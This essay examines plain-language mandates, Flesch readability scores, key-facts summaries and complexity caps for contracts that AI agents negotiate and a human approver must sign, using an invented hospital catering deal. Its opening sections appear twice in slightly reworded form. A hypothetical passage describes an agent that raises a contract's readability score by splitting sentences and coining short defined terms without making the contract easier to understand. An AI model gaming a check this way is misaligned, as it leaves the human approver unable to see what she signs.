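# Plain-language rules and complexity caps for agreements that people must approve

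## The problem and the four kinds of rule

Many agreements bind an organisation only after a particular person or group approves them, as when a manager signs a supply contract or a board votes on a merger. Until recently, people also wrote the text, and they wrote it slowly. Now two AI agents, software systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can bargain for different parties in ordinary language and draft the contract. The *approver*, the person whose consent makes the agreement binding, can receive a text that is longer and more conditional than they can follow. Governments met an older form of this problem in consumer credit, warranties and insurance, where they tried plain-language laws, readability tests, short summaries and limits on length. Anyone who wants people to be able to understand agreements between AI agents will mostly be choosing among those tools.

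In an invented example, a hospital's AI agent and a caterer's AI agent have negotiated a one-year meal-supply contract of 40 pages, which the hospital's manager must approve. The contract contains 30 *conditional terms* (economists call them contingent terms), which are clauses whose effect depends on what happens later. One of them, for example, raises the price per meal if the number of in-patients drops below a set level for two weeks. The contract also makes 12 other documents part of the deal, including a food-safety standard and the caterer's price list, by naming them instead of reproducing them. Lawyers call this *incorporation by reference*. The *operative text* is all the words, data and code that fix what the parties owe each other, wherever they are kept. Here it consists of the 40 pages and the 12 documents. The manager has no legal training and has one free afternoon to review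 it.

### What approval is for

The manager's signature is supposed to express the hospital's consent, give the hospital control over what its agent has done, and leave somebody answerable if the deal goes wrong. It does each of these less well when she cannot follow what she signs. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) summarises the American position on standard form contracts, which is that buyers have a duty to read and are treated as having given "blanket assent" to reasonable terms whether they read them or not. There are exceptions. Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a judge can strike out a term if the buyer had no real chance to assent to it (for instance, because the contract was hard to find or understand) and the term is one-sided enough to shock the conscience. But courts apply these exceptions mainly to protect consumers, and a hospital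 that sent its own agent to negotiate would probably get little sympathy. So the manager's consent is likely to hold up in court even where she did not, in the ordinary sense, consent to much.

The loss of control is easier to see. A veto is useful only if the person holding it can tell what to reject. If the manager doesn't see that a price clause on page 9 combines badly with a minimum-payment clause on page 31, she can't ask for either to change. She can only accept or refuse the whole agreement, and refusing means weeks without a caterer. I suspect most managers in that position would look at the headline price and sign.

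## The problem and the four kinds of rule

Many agreements bind an organisation only after a particular person approves them, as when a manager signs a supply contract or a board votes on a merger. Until recently, people also wrote these agreements, and they wrote them slowly. Now two AI agents, software systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can bargain in ordinary language for different parties and draft the resulting contract. The *approver*, the person whose consent makes the agreement binding, can receive a text that is longer and more conditional than they can follow. Governments met an older form of this problem in consumer credit, warranties and insurance, where they tried plain-language laws, readability tests, short summaries and limits on length. Anyone who wants to keep agreements between AI agents understandable to people will mostly be choosing among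 those tools.

Suppose a hospital wants a caterer for one year. The hospital's AI agent and the caterer's AI agent have drafted a 40-page meal-supply contract, which the hospital's manager, who has no legal training and one free afternoon, must approve. The contract contains 30 *conditional terms*, clauses whose effect depends on what happens later (economists call them contingent terms). For example, the price per meal goes up if the number of in-patients drops below a set level for two weeks. The contract also makes 12 other documents part of the deal, including a food-safety standard and the caterer's price list, by naming them instead of reproducing them, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. The *operative text* is all the words, data and code that fix what the parties owe each other, wherever the parties keep them. Here it consists of the 40 pages and the 12 documents.

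### What approval is for

The manager's signature is supposed to express the hospital's consent, give the hospital control over what its agent has done, and leave somebody answerable if the deal goes wrong. It does all of this less well when she cannot follow what she signs, though her consent is still likely to hold up in court. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print*, summarise the American position on standard form contracts, under which buyers have a duty to read and are treated as having given "blanket assent" to reasonable terms whether they read them or not. Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a judge can strike out a term if the buyer had no real chance to assent to it (because the contract was hard to find or understand, for instance) and the term is also one-sided enough to shock the conscience. But courts use the doctrine mainly to protect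 consumers, and a hospital that sent its own agent to negotiate would probably get little sympathy.

The loss of control is easier to see. A veto is useful only if the person holding it can tell what to reject. If the manager cannot see that a price clause on page 9 combines badly with a minimum-payment clause on page 31, she cannot ask for a change to either. She can only accept or refuse the whole package, and refusing means weeks without a caterer. Most people in her position would presumably check the headline price and sign.

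Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider a rule that every AI agent entering into contracts must have a registered human or company who answers for everything it does. They note that few legal regimes make people liable for actions they could not foresee or avoid, and that ordinary agency law holds a principal only to what fell within the agent's authority. Human approval might get around this difficulty, because the hospital's manager sees the contract before it takes effect, but only if she can understand it. Otherwise she is accountable for something she could not have foreseen or prevented.

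### Not reading, and reading without understanding

An approver can fail to grasp a contract because she never reads it, or because she reads it and does not understand it. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. In the 2009 working paper, which used a smaller sample, the median visit to a retailer's licence page lasted 29 seconds, although the licences averaged 2,277 words and would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. According to *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), the software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering a reward to users who read that far and got in touch, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

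The figure of one or two in 1,000 comes from people buying cheap software. It does not carry over to a hospital manager with a year of patients' meals at stake, who will surely open the file. But she lacks a protection that software buyers might have. Economists have long argued that an "informed minority" can protect non-readers in a mass market. If enough buyers read the terms and walk away from bad ones, a seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer everybody decent terms. Bakos and colleagues doubt that this works for software, since the theoretical example they cite needs 20 to 30% of buyers to be informed. It cannot work even in theory for a contract that two agents wrote for one hospital and one caterer, because there are no other buyers to catch a bad term if the manager misses it.

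Suppose she does read it. At 500 words a page, the 40 pages come to about 20,000 words. At the 250 to 300 words a minute that Bakos and colleagues give for American adults, she would finish in a little over an hour, leaving aside the 12 referenced documents. But she may still be unable to say what the hospital owes in a bad month. Misreading the contract is in some ways worse than skipping it, because she signs with confidence, unaware that she has missed something. It may also need a different remedy. Shortening a document or adding a summary may get it read, but may not help a reader who has read the whole text and misunderstood it.

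### Hard wording and hard content

Some contracts are hard to understand because of how they are written. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with other English texts, including film scripts, newspaper articles and academic papers, in a collection of roughly 10 million words. Contracts made up about 3.5 million of those words, according to MIT News. They had much higher proportions of rare jargon, passive constructions, odd capitalisation and centre-embedded clauses, which sit in the middle of another clause. In an experiment with 108 people, readers recalled and understood less of the excerpts that contained these features, and the embedded clauses reduced recall the most.

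Here is an example of what they mean, invented for the hospital contract: "The price that the Caterer, if the Hospital, having received notice, does not object, may charge shall rise by 3%." An editor can turn this into "The Caterer must tell the Hospital before it raises the price. If the Hospital does not object, the price rises by 3%." The parties' obligations stay the same, and the reader no longer has to keep track of three unfinished clauses. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that in a later study by the same group, lawyers preferred plain English however the researchers put the question, and rated plain contracts as no less enforceable than contracts in legalese.

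Other contracts are hard to understand because of their terms. Take three clauses from the hospital contract, all in plain English. The price per meal rises if wholesale food prices rise by more than 5%. The hospital may order fewer meals if it has fewer patients. The hospital pays for at least 9,000 meals a month at the current price. The manager can easily understand each clause and still miss that, in a month when food is expensive and the hospital has few patients, it will pay a raised price for meals that nobody eats. An editor can't fix this without changing the deal, because the wording isn't the problem.

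Thirty conditional terms make 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), any of which might interact in this way. If each condition can be met or not independently of the others, there are 2³⁰, or just over a billion, possible combinations. These numbers overstate the manager's task, because most of the combinations will never occur and most of the pairs are unrelated. But she has to find out which pairs matter, and to do that she has to keep several clauses in mind at once, some of them in other documents. Cross-references add to the load in the same way. An editor can paste the price list into the main text so that she doesn't have to fetch it, but she still has to combine it with the clause that relies on it. Conditions are often there for good reason, since they let a contract adapt to events, and a rule against them gives up some of that flexibility.

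The distinction between hard wording and hard content isn't always clear, because a badly ordered contract can make simple content look intricate. Still, a useful test for any proposed rule is to imagine that the best possible editor has already revised the text and ask how much of the difficulty remains.

### Why AI agents sharpen the problem

Writing and negotiating a clause used to cost enough to keep most contracts short, except for mass-market forms. In a Federalist Society talk about forms that people sign unread, the speaker explains that a company with thousands of customers can pay lawyers to go over every word because it spreads the bill over all those transactions, while the customer, who makes the deal once, cannot. In a one-year catering contract for a single hospital, neither side could spread the cost very far. A clause on what happens if an outbreak closes two wards might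 have saved the hospital £200 in an average year (again an invented figure), but a lawyer would have charged at least that much to draft and negotiate it.

AI agents may remove the limit that human time and effort place on the length of agreements. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues build on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using a market, such as learning prices and negotiating, shape how firms organise themselves. They list negotiating terms and writing contracts among the jobs that AI agents could do at very low marginal cost. They also say that agents are limited by computing power rather than time, so they can start negotiating earlier than a human would, hold many negotiations at once and continue for longer. Together, these points imply that terms too minor to justify a lawyer's time become worth including, and that negotiations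 no longer end because someone is tired.

Some people look forward to this. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while working on policy at Google DeepMind, Krier expects "hyper-granular contracting", in which agents make deals over things as small as one lorry's fumes on one street. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, uses his example to point out that nobody today would draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution.

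All of this is forecast, and the early evidence is mixed. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question, and note that many economists expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues had language models negotiate simulated supply contracts and found that the models did not add contingency clauses unless prompted to. The hospital contract with its 30 conditions is therefore not what current models produce by default. It is closer to what one would expect from an agent told to cover every eventuality, as a cautious hospital might naturally ask. Even without that instruction, AI may still produce a lot of text. In the National Law Review's *Tips For Working with Counterparties using AI Tools in Contract Negotiations*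 (2026), a lawyer gives the impression, without measurements, that AI can slow negotiations down as easily as speed them up, partly because it generates so much text for business people to digest.

However easy drafting becomes, the manager still reads at 250 to 300 words a minute, and this part of the argument does not depend on any forecast. People used to leave out contract terms that were not worth the trouble of writing. When drafting takes almost no effort, that check disappears, and the burden of an extra clause falls almost entirely on the person who has to read it. Neither agent bears that burden unless someone builds it into their instructions. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same effect in hiring, where easily produced AI-written applications can flood employers and make it harder to choose among them. The blog Knowledge Problem makes the general point that when agents lower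 some transaction costs, others become the limit, such as those of specifying what one wants and monitoring the result. For an agreement that a person must approve, human understanding may well be the next limit.

### Four kinds of rule

A *plain-language mandate* is a legal duty to write a document so that its intended readers can understand it. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* reports that the US government describes plain language as communication that people understand the first time they see or hear it. For example, the US Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 requires sellers who give a warranty to write it in clear language. Such a mandate addresses hard wording, so the two agents would have to simplify the sentence about the 3% price rise but could keep all 30 conditions. Someone also has to judge whether the text is clear enough.

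A *readability score* replaces the judgement with a number. *Beyond Readability* explains that such scores typically use the length of sentences and words as a proxy for how easy a text is to read. A rule might then set a pass mark. This is attractive for agreements between AI agents because software can compute the score instantly, so each agent can check its own draft before the manager sees it. The weakness is that the three clauses about food prices, patient numbers and minimum payments would score well, because they are short sentences made of short words.

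A *key-facts document* is a short summary in a prescribed form that accompanies the full agreement. The American Truth in Lending Act similarly requires lenders to disclose the essential terms and costs of credit in a standardised way. For the hospital, the document might be two pages giving the price per meal, the minimum monthly payment, the ways out of the contract and who pays if the food makes patients ill. These documents mainly address people's failure to read agreements. All 40 pages still bind the hospital, so it matters a great deal what the drafters leave out of the summary and which text prevails if the two disagree.

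A *complexity cap* is an upper limit on the pages, words, clauses, conditions or cross-references in an agreement. Of the four kinds of rule, only a cap acts directly on hard content. A cap of ten conditional terms would force the agents to drop 20 of the 30, however well written, unless they moved the extra terms into a thirteenth document. They would presumably drop the least valuable terms first.

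## Writing a plain-language requirement into law

Blasie (2022), in *The Rise of Plain Language Laws*, searched the constitutions, statutes, regulations and court rules of every American state, the District of Columbia and the federal government and found 776 plain-language laws. The longest earlier list had 89. The drafter of such a law has to decide which documents it covers, what reader it assumes, how to test whether a text is plain, who checks, and what happens when a text fails. Most existing laws come from consumer protection, where one company writes a form for thousands of customers, so they need some adjusting for a contract that two agents wrote for a single manager.

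### Which documents

Blasie sorts the 776 laws by the documents they govern, and gets 873 entries because some laws belong in several categories. Consumer protection accounts for 509 entries (58%), and 212 of those concern insurance. Only 13 entries govern contracts between two businesses or between a business and a government, and they are very narrow, such as Georgia's law for tobacco growers and Texas's four for private prisons. None of the ones Blasie describes deals with anything like a hospital buying meals.

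The broader consumer laws usually cover only contracts up to a certain value. New York's law, *Requirements for use of plain language in consumer transactions* (2020), on the New York State Senate's website, covers home leases and purchases for personal, family or household use, up to $250,000. The limit was $50,000 when Wetter (1985), in *Plain Language in Pennsylvania*, compared the seven state laws then in force. Pennsylvania later set its own limit at $50,000, and *73 Pa. Stat. § 2204* (1993) also excludes insurance policies, commercial leases and the documents of regulated banks and utilities. Wetter suggests that one reason legislators exclude contracts such as mortgages and securities is that buyers in those deals tend to have a lawyer.

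That reasoning doesn't carry over well to agreements between agents. At an invented price of £5 a meal, the hospital's minimum of 9,000 meals a month comes to £540,000 a year, far above any of these ceilings, and the manager may be the only person on her side who reads the contract. A floor makes more sense than a ceiling here, so that the rule covers large deals but not the purchase of a box of gloves. It would be simpler to cover every agreement above the floor that needs a person's approval, whoever drafted it. If the rule covered only agreements that an AI agent wrote, a clerk could retype a few clauses and argue that a human wrote the contract.

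### Which reader

Only 32 of Blasie's laws describe the intended reader in any detail. Some specify the general public or, as in Minnesota's law on disclosures by care homes, "a person of average intelligence and education". Minnesota's law on agricultural contracts adds experience in the industry, so drafters can use terms that farmers know. Alaska requires health-care information that someone with no medical training can understand. New York's rule for contracts in which a company funds a consumer's lawsuit (reproduced on FindLaw) requires wording that an average consumer who makes a reasonable effort can understand without professional help.

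These descriptions are all of an average reader, because a company that prints a form cannot know who will sign it. The hospital's agent does know, and West Virginia's rule for waivers of claims under its human rights act is closer to what the agent needs. It requires the waiver to suit an average person with an education and work background similar to the signer's. A rule for agents could go further and name the approver's post, training and available time. None of the descriptions that Blasie quotes mentions time, although a reader who could understand a text in a week may not be able to in an afternoon.

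A contract written for one named reader may be unclear to others who have to work with it, including the people who order meals on the wards and whoever replaces the manager halfway through the year. A sensible compromise would be to write for a competent person in the manager's job who has never seen the contract before.

### What counts as plain

Blasie distinguishes four types of standard.

| Standard | Entries | What it demands | Example |
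|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 696 | A quality, such as "clear and coherent", with little or no guidance on how to achieve it | Minnesota's care-home disclosures, above |
| Readability | 71 | A pass mark on a formula | Illinois farm production contracts, no harder than a twelfth-grade reading level |
| Features | 41 | Particular habits of writing to use or avoid | New Jersey consumer contracts, which should avoid confusing cross-references, double negatives and exceptions to exceptions |
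| Hybrid | 48 | A formula and a list of features, or a choice between them | Texas prepaid funeral contracts, with two formula scores, an average sentence of at most 19 words and passive verbs in at most 21% of sentences |

Another 16 entries only tell an agency to write a standard. (The five figures add up to 872, so Blasie's table is missing an entry.) Four laws in five are descriptive, presumably because such a law is easy to write and hard to object to. But a business then has to guess how a judge will interpret "clear and coherent".

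Connecticut tried to give businesses both flexibility and certainty. Under *Consumer contract to be written in plain language* (2018), in the Connecticut General Statutes, which is section 42-152, a contract is plain if it satisfies either of two sets of tests. One set is mostly descriptive, and a contract has to comply "substantially" with all nine items:

- short sentences and paragraphs
- everyday words
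- personal pronouns, or the parties' actual or shortened names, when referring to the parties
- simple and active verb forms
- type of readable size
- ink that contrasts with the paper
- headings in bold or otherwise prominent type
- layout and spacing that separate paragraphs and sections from each other and from the edges of the page
- clear and coherent writing and organisation

The alternative set is mostly numerical, and a contract has to meet all eleven items in full:

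- an average of fewer than 22 words per sentence
- no sentence longer than 50 words
- an average of fewer than 75 words per paragraph
- no paragraph longer than 150 words
- an average of fewer than 1.55 syllables per word
- personal pronouns, or the parties' actual or shortened names, as above
- no type smaller than 8 points
- at least three-sixteenths of an inch of blank space between paragraphs and sections
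- at least half an inch of blank space at every border of the page
- bold headings of at least 10 points in a printed contract, or underlined headings in a typewritten one
- lines of no more than 65 characters on average

AI agents would naturally choose the numerical set, since software can check it quickly. But that set has no equivalent of the last descriptive item, so a contract could pass with its clauses in any order. It also allows bad sentences, such as the invented one from the hospital contract: "The price that the Caterer, if the Hospital, having received notice, does not object, may charge shall rise by 3%." That sentence has 20 words and averages at most 1.5 syllables per word. A contract made up entirely of such sentences, in short paragraphs, would meet all of Connecticut's limits on words, sentences and paragraphs.

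The sentence about the 3% rise would fail one of Pennsylvania's guidelines because it has two conditions, notice and the lack of an objection. According to FindLaw, the guidelines that a court there must consider include that a sentence should not contain more than one condition, that a cross-reference should briefly describe what it refers to, and that there should be no exceptions to exceptions. The limit of one condition per sentence is about as close as the plain-language laws come to regulating conditions, but it doesn't cap the total, so the hospital's agent can put 30 conditions into 30 sentences.

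Wetter recounts that a 1983 Pennsylvania bill would have required sentences to average no more than 20 words and words to average no more than 1.5 syllables. Opponents pointed out that many of the bill's own sentences had more than 20 words, and its sponsor conceded that it needed changes "to bring it into conformity with itself". Bankers, retailers and estate agents lobbied against the bill. After more than 80 revisions, the House passed a version without the numerical limits, but it died in the Senate. The state's current law dates from 1993.

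European consumer law has a more demanding test. The European Union's Directive 93/13 (1993), on unfair terms in consumer contracts, requires written terms to be in "plain, intelligible language". In *Kásler* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this requirement to a Hungarian mortgage loan in Swiss francs. The bank had used its buying rate for francs to work out how much the customers owed and its selling rate to work out their repayments, so they paid for the gap between the two. The court held that grammatical wording was not enough, and that the contract also had to explain how the conversion worked, so that an average consumer could assess what it would cost them.

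This is the only test in this section that reaches hard content. Suppose food has become expensive, the caterer has raised its price from £5.00 to £5.40 a meal, and the hospital has empty beds and orders 6,000 meals. Because of the minimum, it pays for 9,000, which comes to £48,600, or £8.10 for each meal eaten. The three clauses that produce this figure are short, use everyday words, and would pass the Connecticut and Pennsylvania tests. Under a test like the one in *Kásler*, the agents would have to show the manager this figure, most obviously by adding a worked example. Adding one is easy, but it is less obvious how many they should give, since 30 conditions produce far more combinations than anyone would read, and whoever picks the examples decides which bad months the manager sees.

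The directive would not protect her, since it covers only consumers and only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Its other main rule is that when the meaning of a written term is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails, which gives the business that wrote the contract a reason to be clear. This rule would not work in the same way for a contract that two agents wrote together, because neither side is obviously the drafter. A different rule could resolve the doubt against the side whose agent proposed the clause, provided the agents keep a log of their negotiation.

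A legislator who does not want to invent a test can refer to an international standard, ISO 24495. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first part, on general principles of plain language, in 2023 and the second, on legal communication, in 2025. The principles are that readers get what they need, can find it, can understand it and can use it, and the guidance includes testing documents on readers. A law could use the standard to give some substance to a phrase like "clear and coherent", but the standard has no pass mark, so the two agents could not check their draft against it and get a yes or no.

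### Who checks

Most consumer contracts are not checked before the customer signs, and a court examines the wording only if there is a dispute. A few states offer an earlier review. In Pennsylvania, a business can submit its form to the attorney general. According to *Our policy in preapproving contracts*, in the Pennsylvania Code, the attorney general's office applies only the readability test and considers the contract as a whole. Under *Effect of preapproval*, in the same code, a business that mentions the approval must state that it does not cover the contract's contents or legality. In 1985, according to Wetter, New Jersey and Minnesota charged $50 for a similar review, and Maine treated a loan form as certified if the state did not respond within 45 days.

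Advance review makes sense for a form because one review covers thousands of signatures. The hospital's contract is used only once, and the manager cannot wait 45 days for a review. The remaining options are automatic checks, which are reliable only for the numerical tests, and review by the manager herself.

Testing the person who approves the agreement may work better than it sounds. Every standard in the table judges the text and infers that a reader will understand it, and Blasie doubts whether any of the laws would take into account how an actual reader reacts. Questioning every customer who signs a mass-market form would be awkward, but questioning one approver takes ten minutes. Before the hospital manager signs, somebody asks her what the hospital would owe in a month with 6,000 meals and high food prices, how it can end the contract, and a few similar questions. If she gets them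 wrong, the draft goes back to the agents. The weak point is the choice of questions. An agent that wants the deal approved should not choose them, and a manager who wants to go home might treat the test as a formality. Nobody seems to have written such a test into a plain-language law, so we can only guess how well it would work.

### What happens on breach

New York's remedy is small. A consumer can recover actual damages plus a $50 penalty, and total penalties in a class action cannot exceed $10,000. A business that tried in good faith to comply owes no penalty (a "safe harbour"). The consumer cannot sue once both sides have done what they promised. The contract stays valid, and the consumer cannot use its unclear language as a defence.

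Pennsylvania is similar in most respects. *Limitations on liability*, in the Pennsylvania Statutes, protects a business that made "a good faith and reasonable effort", bars class actions and keeps the contract valid. The attorney general's advance approval counts as a good-faith effort. Accounts of the fixed damages differ. Blasie (2024), in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, gives them as $100 or the value of the contract, whichever is larger. Tuttle (2010), in *Plain Language Consumer Contract Act*, a post on a Pittsburgh legal blog, gives them as $100, or the contract's value if that is less. On a $40,000 contract, the damages would be $40,000 by Blasie's account and $100 by Tuttle's. The bill the House passed in 1984 had a figure of $100, which fits Tuttle's account better.

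Blasie points out that actual damages are hard to prove. A customer has to show that the unclear wording caused the loss, and rarely has any evidence beyond their own word.

Some laws go much further and invalidate agreements that are not in plain language. Georgia does this for contracts to buy tobacco, and Oregon for agreements that give a lawyer a share of what the client wins. In New Jersey, a court can rewrite an unclear consumer contract, and in many states the regulator can keep an unclear insurance policy off the market. Blasie proposes a general rule under which a standard-form contract would not bind anyone if the average intended customer could not understand it.

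Voiding an unclear contract would hurt the hospital more than the unclear wording does, because its patients would lose their caterer. It would also give each side a way out of a deal it has come to regret. If food prices jumped, the caterer would have a reason to argue that its own agent's clauses were unclear. A narrower remedy would leave the contract standing but stop a party from enforcing an unclear clause that its own agent proposed, which gives each agent a reason to write its own clauses clearly. This remedy does little about clauses that cause problems only in combination. For example, the caterer's agent may have proposed the minimum payment and the hospital's agent the right to order fewer meals, and both clauses are clear.

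A good-faith safe harbour is reasonable for a shopkeeper who did their best with a lease form. But a company whose agent produced 40 dense pages could truthfully say that it had told the agent to write plainly. Any safe harbour should therefore depend on something that happened to the text or the reader, such as the approver correctly answering questions about the agreement before signing.

### Whether clear wording helps, and whether mandates produce it

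The case for plain wording itself is fairly good, as the 2022 recall experiment by Martínez, Mollica and Gibson suggests. In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), the same researchers found that lawyers also recalled and understood less of a text in legalese than of a simplified version with the same meaning, which weakens the objection that lawyers write for other lawyers, who can cope. The lawyers also thought clients would be more likely to sign the simplified contracts.

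*Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which people with no legal training were asked to write laws. They also put clauses in the middle of other clauses, which they did much less when they wrote stories or explained the same laws to a visitor from abroad. People seem to think that laws should be written in this style. Language models learned to write contracts from ones people wrote, so they would probably pick up the habit, but they will change their style when asked.

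There is much less evidence that mandates work. *So Much for Plain Language* (2024), again by Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, compared every law the US Congress passed over several decades with ordinary English texts from the same years, about 225 million words in all. Federal laws were still full of embedded clauses, rare jargon and long sentences, and most of these features had not meaningfully declined since the plain-language movement began in the 1970s. This is discouraging but only indirect evidence about contracts. The best-known federal mandate, the Plain Writing Act of 2010, covers certain agency documents and does not bind Congress when it legislates.

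Nobody has done the equivalent study for consumer contracts. Blasie's 2024 article concludes that the laws have had little effect because they cover too few contracts, their tests do not measure understanding, and they are rarely worth enforcing. These reasons are plausible, but the evidence that contracts haven't improved is weaker. One argument is that legislators would not keep passing such laws if contracts were already clear, but this shows only that some contracts are still bad. In a review of Blasie's survey for the law journal Jotwell, the contracts scholar David Hoffman asks whether firms ignore the rules. He also raises the possibility that the rules protect established companies from new ones by making contracts more expensive to write.

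David Crump, a critic of plain language whom Blasie summarises, raised several objections to it in 2002. One was the expense, which should matter less now that two agents can redraft 40 pages for next to nothing. Another was that familiar legal phrases have settled meanings, so new wording invites lawsuits. That objection still holds, and it is a reason to let the agents keep a term like "indemnity" as long as they explain it. Crump also objected that plain language stops parties from being vague on purpose when they cannot agree. Suppose the two agents could not settle who pays for meals that arrive cold, and covered the gap with a phrase about "appropriate adjustment". The vague phrase may well have made the deal possible, but the manager signing for the hospital would want to know that the question is still open.

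## Setting a readability score

A drafter who wants a test that software can apply will probably choose one of two related formulas. Rudolf Flesch, who wrote guides to plain English, devised the Flesch Reading Ease score in the 1940s:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Easier texts get higher scores. Rustad (2022), in *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts*, gives the usual bands, in which 60 to 69 is "standard", 50 to 59 "fairly difficult", 30 to 49 "difficult" and anything below 30 "very confusing". The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers derived for the US Navy in the 1970s, turns the same two averages into a number of years of American schooling:

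Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A lower number means easier text on a school-grade scale but harder text on the Reading Ease scale, so a rule has to name its formula. *Readability Requirements* (2025), a chart of American state rules from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), summarises a Rhode Island bulletin as requiring a "Flesch score" of at most 8.9 for health policies. That makes sense as a school grade, but on the Reading Ease scale it would require policies to be nearly unreadable.

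Both formulas use only the numbers of sentences, words and syllables in a text, so reversing the order of the words in every sentence would leave the score unchanged. Flesch fitted his constants to schoolchildren's results on reading tests, and the formula works tolerably well on ordinary prose because people writing about difficult things tend to use long words in long sentences. Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026), in *Read But Not Understood?*, point out that the formulas leave out layout, the order of ideas and short jargon such as "lien".

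The tangled sentence about the 3% price rise in the hospital contract scores 59.6, and the plain rewrite scores 64.9. Most people would find the rewrite far easier to follow, but the formula scores it only about five points higher.

### The insurance minimum of 40

American law uses readability scores mostly for insurance. In the NAIC's chart, 31 states and the District of Columbia require a Reading Ease score of at least 40 for at least one kind of policy. Connecticut, Florida, Michigan and New York require 45, and Maine, Massachusetts and North Carolina require 50. Nine states have no readability rules for insurance. According to Insurance Journal (2018), many of the other states adopted some version of the NAIC's model law on simplifying policies. A typical law also requires type of at least 10 points and a table of contents for any policy longer than three pages or 3,000 words.

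Enforcement is light. In most of these states, the insurer calculates the score itself and certifies it when it files the policy, and the regulator can often accept a lower score. Florida allows a lower score where the law requires specific wording.

A score of 40 is also undemanding, since it falls in the middle of the "difficult" band. Rustad argues that the average American adult reads at an eighth-grade level and needs a text that scores at least 60. He scores Microsoft's 32-page service agreement at 58.8, which would meet every insurance minimum above, but he still calls it difficult to read. He describes a New York University study of 264 consumer software licences. On average they were as hard to read as a scientific paper, yet they passed the insurance test by a wide margin.

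Raising the pass mark can make a contract less precise, though, because it limits the drafter's choice of words. If the words in a contract average 1.7 syllables, sentences of about 22 words are short enough to reach 40. To reach 60 with the same words, the sentences would have to average fewer than three words, so the drafter has to use shorter words instead. At 15 words a sentence, the words can average at most about 1.55 syllables. A contract for hospital meals can hardly avoid words like "refrigerated", "allergen" and "contamination", and replacing them could make it vaguer about things that matter to patients. Schwarcz and colleagues make a similar point about consumer contracts, where writing to the reader's level of education might mean giving less detail. For a manager who reads reports as part of her job, 50 seems a fair compromise, although any number is partly arbitrary.

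### Passing without getting simpler

Suppose the hospital contract has a clause on what happens when an outbreak closes wards. It has 100 words, 170 syllables and six conditions, and the caterer's agent has written it as two sentences. Its Reading Ease score is

206.835 − 1.015 × 50 − 84.6 × 1.7 = 12.3

which fails everywhere. The agent then breaks the clause into five sentences with the same words. The average sentence drops from 50 words to 20, and the score becomes

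206.835 − 1.015 × 20 − 84.6 × 1.7 = 42.7

The school grade falls from 24 to about 12, and the clause now meets the insurance minimum of 40. The manager may well find the new version easier to read, but she still has to combine all six conditions to work out what the hospital owes.

An agent told to reach 40 has other easy ways to raise the score. It can write "you" instead of "the Hospital", which saves three syllables each time and probably helps the reader. It can also invent short defined terms, though these probably make the contract no easier to understand. If the contract defines "Base" as the minimum monthly payment and "Dip" as any fortnight with few patients, the agent can write "The Base falls by a tenth in a Dip." This sentence scores 113, above the nominal maximum of 100, but the manager has to look up two definitions to understand it.

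Averaging the score over a whole contract creates another loophole. A 1,000-word contract could consist of the outbreak clause in its original two sentences and 900 words of routine text in 20-word sentences, again with 1.7 syllables a word. It would score 41.4 and pass with the outbreak clause unchanged. The hardest wording can be in the clauses that matter most to the reader. According to Rustad, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, examined credit card contracts and found that the arbitration clause, which keeps customers out of court, was harder to read than the rest in almost every case. A rule can avoid the loophole by scoring each clause separately. Massachusetts does something similar for Medicare supplement policies, which are private top-up health insurance, by requiring every rider to reach 50 on its own.

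None of these fixes would catch the clauses on food prices, patient numbers and minimum payments that could leave the hospital paying £8.10 for each meal eaten. Those clauses together score about 74, which is rated "fairly easy" in Rustad's bands.

### Whether contracts are as hard to read as people claim

Much of the case for plain-language laws rests on scores like these. Benoliel and Becher's *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019) applied the Flesch tests to the terms that users accept when they sign in to 500 popular American websites. According to Rustad, more than 99% of the terms were too hard for the average American adult. He got a similar result when he scored the terms of the largest American retailers, software companies, digital companies, banks and card issuers. Overall, he found that their terms required a college reading level, at least six grades above the average adult's.

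Arbel (2024), in *The Readability of Contracts*, disputes that there is a readability crisis. He used machine learning to analyse 2 million contracts from several decades and many industries, and found that the median consumer agreement had almost the same readability score as a daily news article. He also calls the belief that Americans cannot read past an eighth-grade level an unsubstantiated myth.

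The two sides disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. Benoliel and Becher compared contracts with what they took to be the average adult's reading level, eighth grade, and Arbel compared them with news articles that adults read every day. Both results could be right if news articles are harder than eighth grade too. The samples differ as well, and the sign-in terms of popular websites may be harder to read than typical consumer agreements. Arbel also found that the tools the plain-language movement recommends can give the same text scores up to 4.6 grades apart, enough to move a contract from tenth grade to college.

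Such gaps could arise because programs count differently. The three hospital clauses score 74 if software counts "9,000" as three syllables, the way people say it, and 83 if it counts every figure as one syllable. Headings, abbreviations and numbered lists presumably cause similar trouble. A rule therefore has to specify how to count, as Connecticut's insurance law does, or name one program that both agents must use. Otherwise, each agent can pick the tool that gives its draft the best score.

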